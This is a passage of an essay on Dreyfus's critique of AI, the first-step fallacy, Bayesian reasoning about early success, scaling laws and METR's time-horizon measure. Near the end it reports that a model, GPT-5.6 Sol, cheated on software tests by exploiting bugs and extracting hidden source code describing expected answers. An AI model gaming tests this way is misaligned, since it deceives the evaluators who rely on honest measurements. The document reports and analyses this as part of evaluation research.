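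Language models use a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: the query, the key and the value. To score how much one word matters to another, it multiplies each number in the second word's query by the matching number in the first word's key and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. In "The toy box was in the pen", for example, the scores for "pen" might be 2 for "box", 1 for "toy" and 0 for "the", leaving the other words aside. The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

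This answers much of Dreyfus's objection. The network recomputes the weights for every text, so the same word can matter in one context and not in another. It also doesn't need a table of combinations. A text of 1,000 words has a million ordered pairs to score, and the network repeats the process in many layers, so later layers can compare combinations that earlier ones have formed. This repetition also addresses the problem of the circle, since a rough guess about the situation in one layer can improve the choice of relevant words in the next.

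*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats the question as settled. It says older programs got stuck because they had to work through every conceivable course of events, whereas a language model goes straight to the plausible continuations. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, defends a version of Dreyfus's critique but grants that attention can "zero in" on relevant features without an endless regress, in which each rule needs another rule to say when it applies.

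Both accounts describe what the mechanism can do, but not how reliably it does it. The person who writes a prompt also does part of the work of selecting relevant facts, by choosing what to mention. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models with a written question about the frame problem, the version of the relevance problem that philosophers usually discuss. A model may answer it well because its training data includes decades of philosophers' discussion of the puzzle. A harder test is to bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, or to see whether the model uses a fact when nobody points to it.

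In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. For instance, they added that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were rather small. Models often subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent across the models tested.

Gu and colleagues did the second in *SimpleToM* (2024), using short stories about everyday life. In one, Mary carries a can of crisps to the till in a shop, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers put its earlier answer about what the character knew in the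 prompt and guided its reasoning, the scores rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent.

GPT-4o had the social knowledge but did not apply it, which is exactly the relevance problem. Yet a few sentences of prompting largely removed the failure, so it was hardly a barrier in principle. Even early models trained to reason before answering needed less help. With learned attention, the relevance problem has become a question of how often models make errors. Dreyfus expected worse because he thought no practical way of gathering statistics would solve it.

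### A body, or only a language?

A television programme once used the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, to counter Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. Madeleine had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she was nothing like a computer, because she had feelings, could talk with people, and had a body, with an inside and an outside, that could move around in the world. He thought such bodily skills and the imagination they support might be necessary for learning common sense, even from books.

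According to Guo (2026), Dreyfus held that intelligence comes from the body's practical dealings with its surroundings, while the sociologist Harry Collins held that a person can acquire the same abilities through immersion in a community's language. Language models are a more extreme test than Madeleine because they have no body at all, so if they have common sense, Dreyfus was wrong that intelligence depends on the body.

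Collins does not claim these models as a victory, however. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) calls their improvement in handling language startling, but argues that learning from the internet is not the same as being brought up in a society. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne compare how models gather data with how physicists came to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. If the physicists' reasons never reached print, a model trained on text could not have learned them. In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, Halpin (2025) likewise considers Dreyfus's critique of the older AI powerful, but faults neural-network research for still locating intelligence in the individual.

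The evidence on physical common sense favours Collins over Dreyfus, with a qualification. For *Global PIQA* (2025), Chang, Arnett and colleagues had 335 researchers from 65 countries write two-choice questions about everyday situations in 116 language varieties. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little text online, on a test where guessing gives 50 per cent. Someone who has learned from experience how to dry a wet shoe knows it in every language she speaks. The models' knowledge seems more closely tied to the amount of text in each language, as Dreyfus might have predicted. But many of the questions concerned local foods and customs, and a model that reads a language poorly will fail even if it knows the answer, so the gap does not measure physical understanding alone.

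Developers have also begun to give such models bodies. The company Physical Intelligence further trained a model that had learned from images and text so that it could control wheeled robots with arms. In *π0.5* (2025), it reported that these robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and labelled images from the web. The robots still made mistakes, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles.

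Dreyfus expected bodily skill to come first and to be the basis for understanding everything else. In this experiment, a model acquired much of its general knowledge before it had a body, and that knowledge helped it act in unfamiliar rooms. The robots have no needs and cannot feel an injury, so the experiment counts against the strong condition in the 1988 essay, at least for housework. It doesn't show that text and pictures are enough, because the robots also learned from recordings of robots controlled by people.

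### Needs, rewards and care

In 1992 Dreyfus considered reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. The rules of a game determine the reward, but he objected that in ordinary life somebody would have to write a rule for how satisfying each action is in each situation. He argued that people neither have nor need such a rule, because they can sense directly from their needs, desires and emotions whether what they are doing is appropriate.

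Developers have found a way round this that again relies on human judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Nobody had to write a rule for what makes an answer appropriate. However, the model still has no needs of its own, and it learns to produce answers that people approve of.

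Dreyfus's defenders now rely mainly on this point. Shakeri argues that a language model calculates which words are relevant but does not care about them, and that nothing is at stake for it. Shakeri adds that the model can assign 60 per cent confidence to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, but cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to the false statements that models make with full confidence. It attributes them to a system that imitates the relations between words without living in the world that gives them meaning.

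Fabricated answers are a real weakness, but they have a simpler explanation. A model trained to produce plausible text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, whether or not care is what it lacks. Shakeri's argument is harder to test because Shakeri concedes the engineering success and asks only what the machine is doing when it performs a task. Dreyfus also asked whether the machine could perform the task at all. A machine could handle the full range of human intellectual tasks without caring about any of them, which would refute Dreyfus's forecast but not Shakeri's point.

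Schuering and Schmid treat the two questions as one. They conclude that systems combining learning with explicit knowledge have come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense but have not yet disproved him, partly because such systems only predict what they should do and don't know what they are doing. Their evidence of progress is weak, since the voice assistant they cite needs very little common sense to report local traffic. They also say Dreyfus argued that AI could never have common sense, but in 1992 he wrote that nobody had proved even the symbolic approach impossible, and claimed only that there was no reason to think it would succeed.

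### Learning on the job

Dreyfus's more practical objection to networks that learn from fixed examples was that they cannot detect when a change in the world means that what they have learned no longer applies. He gave the example of the 1973 energy crisis, when even the experts who might have retrained a network would not have known the new correct answers. He called for a system that "learns on its own how to cope with the environment".

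This objection still has force. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so it does not learn from its work the way an employee does. *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that a user insults on Friday, which is unlikely to treat him any differently on Monday. Developers have since added memory features that save notes and insert them into later prompts. These notes can record an insult or a customer's preferences, but they do not change the model's underlying skills.

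Changing the weights after release is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, train on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0 per cent after training on its notes as well, once it had learned by reinforcement which notes helped. But when the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at the earlier ones. Neural networks have had this tendency to overwrite old learning since the 1980s, and it would be a serious problem in a job that requires learning new things while remembering earlier training.

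Dreyfus did not think the problem was hopeless. Though a persistent critic of first-step thinking, he called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction" because it resembles the way people acquire most skills, by trial and error and without a teacher. He still expected no substantial progress in the foreseeable future, because nobody understood how the brain does it and computers had too little memory. He noted that the brain has hundreds of thousands of billions of adjustable connections, which is at least roughly 300 times the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek-V3. A weight is not the same as a connection between neurons, but developers evidently did not need to match the brain's size, or understand how it works, to get much further than he expected.

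## When is early progress good evidence of final success?

By making an exception for reinforcement learning, Dreyfus accepted that an early result can count as a step if there are other reasons to think the research is heading in the right direction. How much the result itself adds to those reasons is a question of logic, and one can study it without first settling what machines can do.

Early success doesn't prove that a path leads to general intelligence, but it does support the claim. The first-step inference assumes that if the path leads there, early programs will succeed, and concludes from their success that it does. By the same reasoning, a wet street would prove that it had rained, even though a burst pipe could also have wetted it. The wet street is still some evidence of rain. If A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. The mathematician George Pólya called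 this "the fundamental inductive pattern", in a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*.

### How much an early success is worth

Bayes's rule gives the size of the increase. Let H be the claim that the path leads to the goal, and E the early success. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), with the notation slightly changed, the rule is

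P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

P(E | H) is the probability of the early success if the path is right, and P(E | not H) is its probability if the path is wrong. Suppose an observer gives the path a 0.2 probability of being right before seeing the success, and P(E | H) is 0.9. The observer's updated probability then depends only on P(E | not H).

| Probability of the success on a wrong path | Calculation | Probability that the path is right, after the success |
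|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) | 0.69 |

The figures are invented, but they show what Dreyfus and the AI researchers disagreed about. In these terms, Dreyfus's objection to STUDENT was that a program could easily solve algebra problems even if its methods would never extend to ordinary conversation. Newell, Shaw and Simon assumed the opposite about chess. Winning at chess turned out to be much weaker evidence than they had supposed, because Deep Blue won by searching very fast. We therefore need to know how a program succeeded to judge what its success is evidence for.

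Researchers also choose which problems to attack and which results to announce. Suppose a team on a wrong path tries ten unrelated tasks, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Someone who hears only that the team has had a success should use this figure instead of 0.1. On the right path, with a 0.9 chance on each task, at least one success is practically certain. The probability that the path is right is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65), or about 0.28, compared with 0.69 after success in a single attempt. Bar-Hillel's complaint that his colleagues had solved the simplest problems first is a version of this point.

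Several weak successes can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. A success that is 1.5 times as likely on the right path as on a wrong one multiplies the odds of being on the right path by 1.5. If those odds start at 1 to 4, four such successes raise them to about 5 to 4, a probability of 0.56. But if all four rely on the same trick, the first makes the others nearly certain on either path, and the probability stays close to the 0.27 reached after the first. Pólya noted that, similarly, a new confirmation of a mathematical conjecture adds a lot of support if it is very different from the earlier ones and only a little if it resembles them.

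As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if two people agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data, any remaining dispute comes from their starting probabilities. After the strongest success in the table, an observer who began at 0.8 would be at 0.97, while one who began at 0.02 would be at 0.16. Simon could defend a high starting probability with his theory of problem solving, and Dreyfus could defend a low one with his account of human skill. Anyone who starts at zero, because he thinks the path cannot lead to the goal, will stay at zero no matter how much progress the machines make.

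### Four conditions for extrapolating

Even good evidence that a path is right does not show how long it is. Someone who extrapolates expects a measured quantity to keep rising until it reaches the goal. This is reasonable under four conditions:

- The quantity measures the goal, or something that reliably brings the goal with it. Otherwise it can reach its target while the goal is still missing.
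- Researchers know how far away the goal is on that measure. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a gain covers half the distance or a millionth of it.
- The method behind the early gains still works further on.
- The goal does not also require something that the measure leaves out.

The monkey in the tree meets some of the conditions on this list. A flight to the moon does require height, and the distance is known to be about 384,000 kilometres, so a monkey 30 metres up has covered less than a ten-millionth of it. The monkey fails because climbing stops working at the treetop, and because the journey also requires a way to breathe and steer where there is no air.

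Height is also a poor guide to who is on the right path. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, but liquid-fuelled rockets later took people to the moon. Dreyfus suggested in 1965 that the man in the tree would have done better to come down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel. Neither would have taken him any higher, so neither would have counted as progress if measured by height.

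Early progress did lead to success in sequencing the human genome. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within fifteen years. By the autumn of 1998, the laboratories had finished only about 6 per cent. At that average pace, the work would have taken more than a century, but the project declared it complete in April 2003, two years early. The organisers had good reason to expect a faster pace. The number of letters read directly measured progress towards the goal, they knew the total, and a procedure that worked on one stretch of DNA usually worked on the next. Much of the remaining work depended on more and better machines.

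Even so, the method left about 8 per cent of the genome out of the 2003 sequence, much of it highly repetitive. The machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, and fragments from repetitive stretches look too alike to put in order. Scientists filled in most of the missing parts only in 2022, with machines that read much longer pieces. Progress in sequencing was also a poor guide to progress in medicine. When President Clinton announced a first draft in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. A treatment requires a great deal besides a sequence, so the share of letters read does not measure progress towards that goal.

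Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, shows how progress can stall. Its engineers aimed for computers that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences, or single steps of deduction, a second. They built machines far faster than those they had started with. The project's larger aim was a new generation of intelligent computers, but Mitchell reports that it ran into brittleness, the tendency to fail in unfamiliar situations, and a lack of generality. Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, failed in a similar way. She attributes this to common sense that the specialists used without noticing and so never put into the rules. Faster deduction could not supply knowledge that was missing from the premises. The engineers could measure inferences per second precisely, but nobody knew how many would amount to intelligence, or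 whether any number would.

### Is intelligence a continuum?

In a 2021 paper, Mitchell restated the first-step fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She thought that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Her examples were Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3.

The belief in a continuum could be true, so it is not strictly a fallacy, but taking it for granted is a mistake. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarizes a talk Mitchell gave that year, in which she made a more cautious version of the argument. She argued that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind people use in everyday life, and that advances in the first "may not apply" to the second. This version is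 easier to defend, but it leaves open how often they do apply.

The other fallacies in the 2021 paper help explain why extrapolation is so difficult in AI. People misjudge how far AI has to go because they do not notice how complex their own effortless abilities are. As late as 2016, Andrew Ng, a leading researcher on neural networks, thought AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The names people give programs and tests also make AI look closer to the goal than it is. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell extended the complaint to benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to compare systems.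 Machines had outscored people on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, but the tests covered only limited versions of those abilities, and many could be passed with shortcuts.

The three systems on Mitchell's list have fared differently. Deep Blue's chess hardware led to little beyond chess. IBM promoted Watson heavily for medicine, then sold much of that business in 2022. GPT-3's developers extended the same method a long way, and its direct descendants include the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That makes GPT-3 a better candidate for a step toward general intelligence than the other two, though it does not show how far the method can go. Mitchell also wrote that playing charades required acting, language and an understanding of other minds at a level far beyond the AI of 2021. That would be hard to defend today for language. She called it a matter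 of debate whether neural networks needed only more layers and more data or were missing something more fundamental.

Since then, Mitchell has put more weight on how people measure intelligence. In October 2025 she wrote in her newsletter, *AI*, about going beyond simple accuracy when testing whether models can reason abstractly. The following spring, she and the neuroscientist John Krakauer gathered researchers to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she said that cognitive scientists consider intelligence much broader than solving tasks, and that benchmark achievements often don't hold up in the real world. The article adds that AGI has no agreed definition, which will make it hard to know whether anyone has achieved it.

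If that is right, we can't extrapolate to AGI, because we can neither measure progress towards it nor tell how far away it is. But a vague goal also makes it hard to say that machines are still far from it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, describes a *Nature* article in which four academics argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent systems already exist. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say people can recognise clear cases without one. Mitchell and these four could agree on every test result and still disagree about how far machines are from AGI.

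### The opposite error

Critics of AI can make the reverse mistake by inferring from an obstacle or slow progress that the goal is out of reach. Papert accused Dreyfus of taking the technical difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declaring them absolute obstacles for all programs. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to check the items in a long list one by one to find the right one, and concluded that no digital computer could do it fast enough. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. For a million items, this takes about 20 comparisons.

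Slow progress is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because progress would also be slow on a long path that leads to the goal. McCarthy (1986) recalled in *Reply to Dreyfus's* that his programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. Suppose that slow progress has a probability of 0.9 if the path is wrong and 0.7 if it is right but long. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.2 that the path is right should then lower it only to 0.16. For someone like Simon, who expected success within a decade or two, slow progress on the right path might have a probability of just 0.1, and the 0.2 would fall to 0.03. Twenty years of slow progress therefore damaged Simon's forecasts much more than McCarthy's.

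Dreyfus thought the evidence was easier to interpret. He acknowledged that it is hard to show research is misguided if its defenders demand proof that success is impossible. But anyone willing to accept empirical evidence, he wrote, "has only to look at the promises and the results". This comparison tests the forecasters more than the method. Mitchell lists forecasts that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. None came true, yet Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. Neural networks disappointed researchers for much longer. Networks with many layers had existed since the 1970s, but they became widely useful only around 2010, when researchers had enormous data sets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. A critic who judged the approach by its results in the 1990s would have missed that it lacked these things.

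An obstacle can justify calling a goal impossible if a well-tested theory shows that the obstacle blocks every method of a given kind, as atomic theory does for the alchemists' methods. Dreyfus had no such theory about computers, and the limits he described depended on his assumptions about how programs had to work.

In 2012 Dreyfus nevertheless made his strongest claim, that there was no reason to think any progress was being made towards AI, or even that AI was possible. If it was impossible, he added, talk of incremental progress made no sense. That is correct, since nobody can get closer to a place that doesn't exist, but it applies only if AI really is impossible. Having no reason to think AI possible would not show that it is impossible. The human brain also gave at least one reason to think it possible, because the brain is a physical system with general intelligence, and Dreyfus himself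 had granted that a computer could in principle simulate it.

The claim that there was no reason to see any progress is stronger than it sounds, because by Bayes's rule a success is no evidence of progress only if it is at least as likely on a wrong path as on the right one. That may have been roughly true of STUDENT. It is much less plausible for translating natural language, which Dreyfus had classified as something digital computers could not do. On his account, good machine translation was very unlikely, so he should have changed his mind about where the barrier was when it arrived. Good translation is weaker evidence that the same methods lead to general intelligence, since a system might translate well and still be unable to do much else.

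### Steps in hindsight

A failed method can still produce something useful. No alchemist's recipe made gold, but alchemists developed distillation techniques that chemists kept using, and in 1669 Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while looking for the philosopher's stone. Physicists who later turned other elements into gold relied on a theory of matter that chemists had helped to build. Earlier work can sensibly be counted as a step towards a success if, without it, the success would have come later or cost more. By that test, alchemy was a step towards making gold, though a very indirect one.

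Some early AI work carried over into later systems, and some did not. Later translation systems took almost nothing from the hand-written dictionaries and grammars of the 1950s. AlphaZero does not use the scoring formulas of older chess programs, but it searches ahead as they did. Rosenblatt's perceptron looked like a dead end in 1970, but its basic idea of adjusting numerical weights on examples is now part of nearly every leading system. In 1970 nobody could have told from the perceptron's performance alone that it would contribute to later systems and the translation dictionaries would not.

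This broader sense of "step" is little help for forecasting. The disputed inference was that more work of the same kind would reach the goal. If an early success contributes only after someone invents a different method, the date of final success depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule. An alchemist who said in 1500 that his work would one day help people make gold would have been right, but he would have had no good grounds for saying so and could not have said when it would happen.

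Dreyfus saw value of this kind even in the programs he attacked. In 1965 he described recent work in AI as a crucial experiment that had disconfirmed the assumption that all thinking can be broken down into discrete, determinate operations. He hoped this result would lead researchers to develop machines that process information more globally. If the failed programs did help turn researchers towards such machines, they were steps towards AI because they helped rule out the assumption. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that there was no reason to see any progress.

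## Does the case for scaling commit the first-step fallacy?

When Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems, he had a few programs and a theory of problem solving, but no measure of how fast machines were approaching that goal. People who now expect scaling to produce general intelligence have years of measurements, which makes their case much stronger than his. They still need a reason to think that improvement in what they measure will lead to general intelligence, and whether they commit the fallacy depends on how good that reason is.

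### Why advocates trust the trend

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Some of these trends held through more than seven successive tenfold increases without flattening. But all the points on such a curve come from one method and one kind of test. They are strong evidence that the curve will continue a little further, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

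Advocates also point out that one method now serves many purposes. Bobrow wrote STUDENT specifically for algebra problems, and it could not translate text. A language model trained once on a broad mixture of text can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Dreyfus objected that STUDENT exploited a peculiarity of one kind of problem, and that objection is much harder to make against such a model.

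A newer argument is that AI speeds up AI research. If a model does part of the work of building its successor, the successor arrives sooner and does more of the work on the next one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

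Unlike the case for scaling, this last argument doesn't require that larger models of the present kind are enough, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Someone who thinks general intelligence needs several new inventions can still expect it soon, if AI helps people make them.

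### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average prediction error on text.
- N is the number of weights in the model (its parameters).
- D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one.
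- E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit the measurements.

L is the average of the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token adds no error if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

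*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the size term A/N^α means doubling N^0.34, so N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Training takes computing power of roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much. The table shows the calculation for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text.

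| | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | About 540 billion weights, 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Data term | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Total error L | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Perplexity, e^L | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Perplexity expresses the error as a number of equally likely choices. At a perplexity of 6.9, predicting the next token is about as hard as guessing among seven equally likely tokens. Using 91 times as much computing power lowers the perplexity to about six. Dreyfus had allowed in 1972 that AI might lie on a continuum where each gain is harder to achieve than the one before, and text prediction fits that description. The formula shows steeply diminishing returns but no barrier. It assumes that all the training text is new, though developers who run short of new text have to repeat some of it.

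The formula does not connect L to intelligence. Suppose that 10 tokens in a text of 10,000 are the results of calculations, and that training raises the probability the model gives them from 1 to 90 per cent. The model goes from almost never producing these answers to nearly always producing them, yet L falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2 per cent. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about rare words. The example also supports the case for scaling, because it shows that a large gain in ability can come with only a tiny improvement in L.

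Comparison with people poses a bigger problem for treating L as a measure of intelligence. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did. If low error on text amounted to general intelligence, those models would already have been more generally intelligent than those people. The scaling law therefore meets only one of the conditions for a sound extrapolation, that the method keeps working further on, and only for predicting text. Nobody knows at what value of L, if any, a model would have general intelligence.

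Developers still find perplexity useful. In November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time. According to Zvi in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI also proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity can serve that purpose without measuring intelligence.

### A measure in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to connect progress in language models with what people do. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR first assigns each task a human time, usually by having professionals do it. It then runs the model on the tasks several times and fits a curve of the form

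S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where S(t) is the model's success rate on tasks that take people a time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

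The measurements then became even harder to interpret. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies as cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR did not accept any figure in that range as a measure of what the model could do.

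Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that AI fails at some simple spatial problems that people solve in seconds, yet can do in seconds some routine mathematics that would take people a very long time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, called the whole exercise flawed for a similar reason, though he praised the care that had gone into the tasks. Success within METR's suite clearly does depend on how long the tasks take people, so the measure works for tasks of that kind, though it may fail for others.

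### From twelve hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The horizon has to grow from 12 hours by a factor of 13.9 to reach it, which takes 3.8 doublings. When METR (2026) released the current suite, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Counting from February 2026, models would reach a working month in 338 days at the faster rate, in January 2027, or in 745 days at the slower rate, in February 2028.

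The forecast is a modest extension of the curve. It adds fewer than four doublings to the roughly 14 since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. A bigger problem is that nobody knows exactly where the models are on the curve, so the next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
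|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 33 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 24 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months |

The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis without treating these times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, a shift that large would move the date by about three and a half months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The data needed to test for this were not public.

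The choice of doubling time matters most, and it depends on why progress sped up after 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the speedup largely to reinforcement learning, for which developers had previously used little of their computing power. They could increase that share quickly at first, but once it is large, further growth requires more computing power overall. The post therefore predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If this is right, the 89-day rate reflects a temporary speedup, and the two-year answer is safer.

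Even if the horizon reaches 167 hours on schedule, the model will complete only half of a set of month-long software tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection soon after METR published the first chart. Many readers took the chart as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away, but METR had extrapolated only to month-long software tasks.

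### The 80% fallacy and the 80% horizon

A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, so METR's 80% horizon offers a way to test Bar-Hillel's warning that the last part of a job takes most of the work.

Ord proposed a simple model of how the two horizons are related. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever it has done so far. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

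S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, which is 0.09 of the 50% horizon. The model failed more often on short tasks than its results on long ones would suggest.

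One possible explanation is that a model's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then or has learned to correct its mistakes. Ord accepted this explanation in 2026 and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that such curves cannot show how failure rates change within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

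For example, suppose the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on 30 per cent of tasks and ten hours on the rest. Overall success then drops to 80 per cent at about 26 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 291 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. In this example, the pattern arises because the model is worse at certain tasks, including some short ones, not because its failure rate falls as it works on a task.

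Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations. If failure were mostly bad luck, a model that failed a task once would often succeed on the next attempt. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates from METR's repeated runs show no clear sign that failure rates fall during a task, though they rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. For five leading models on the older suite, the estimates suggest that failure rates rise. On the newer suite, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

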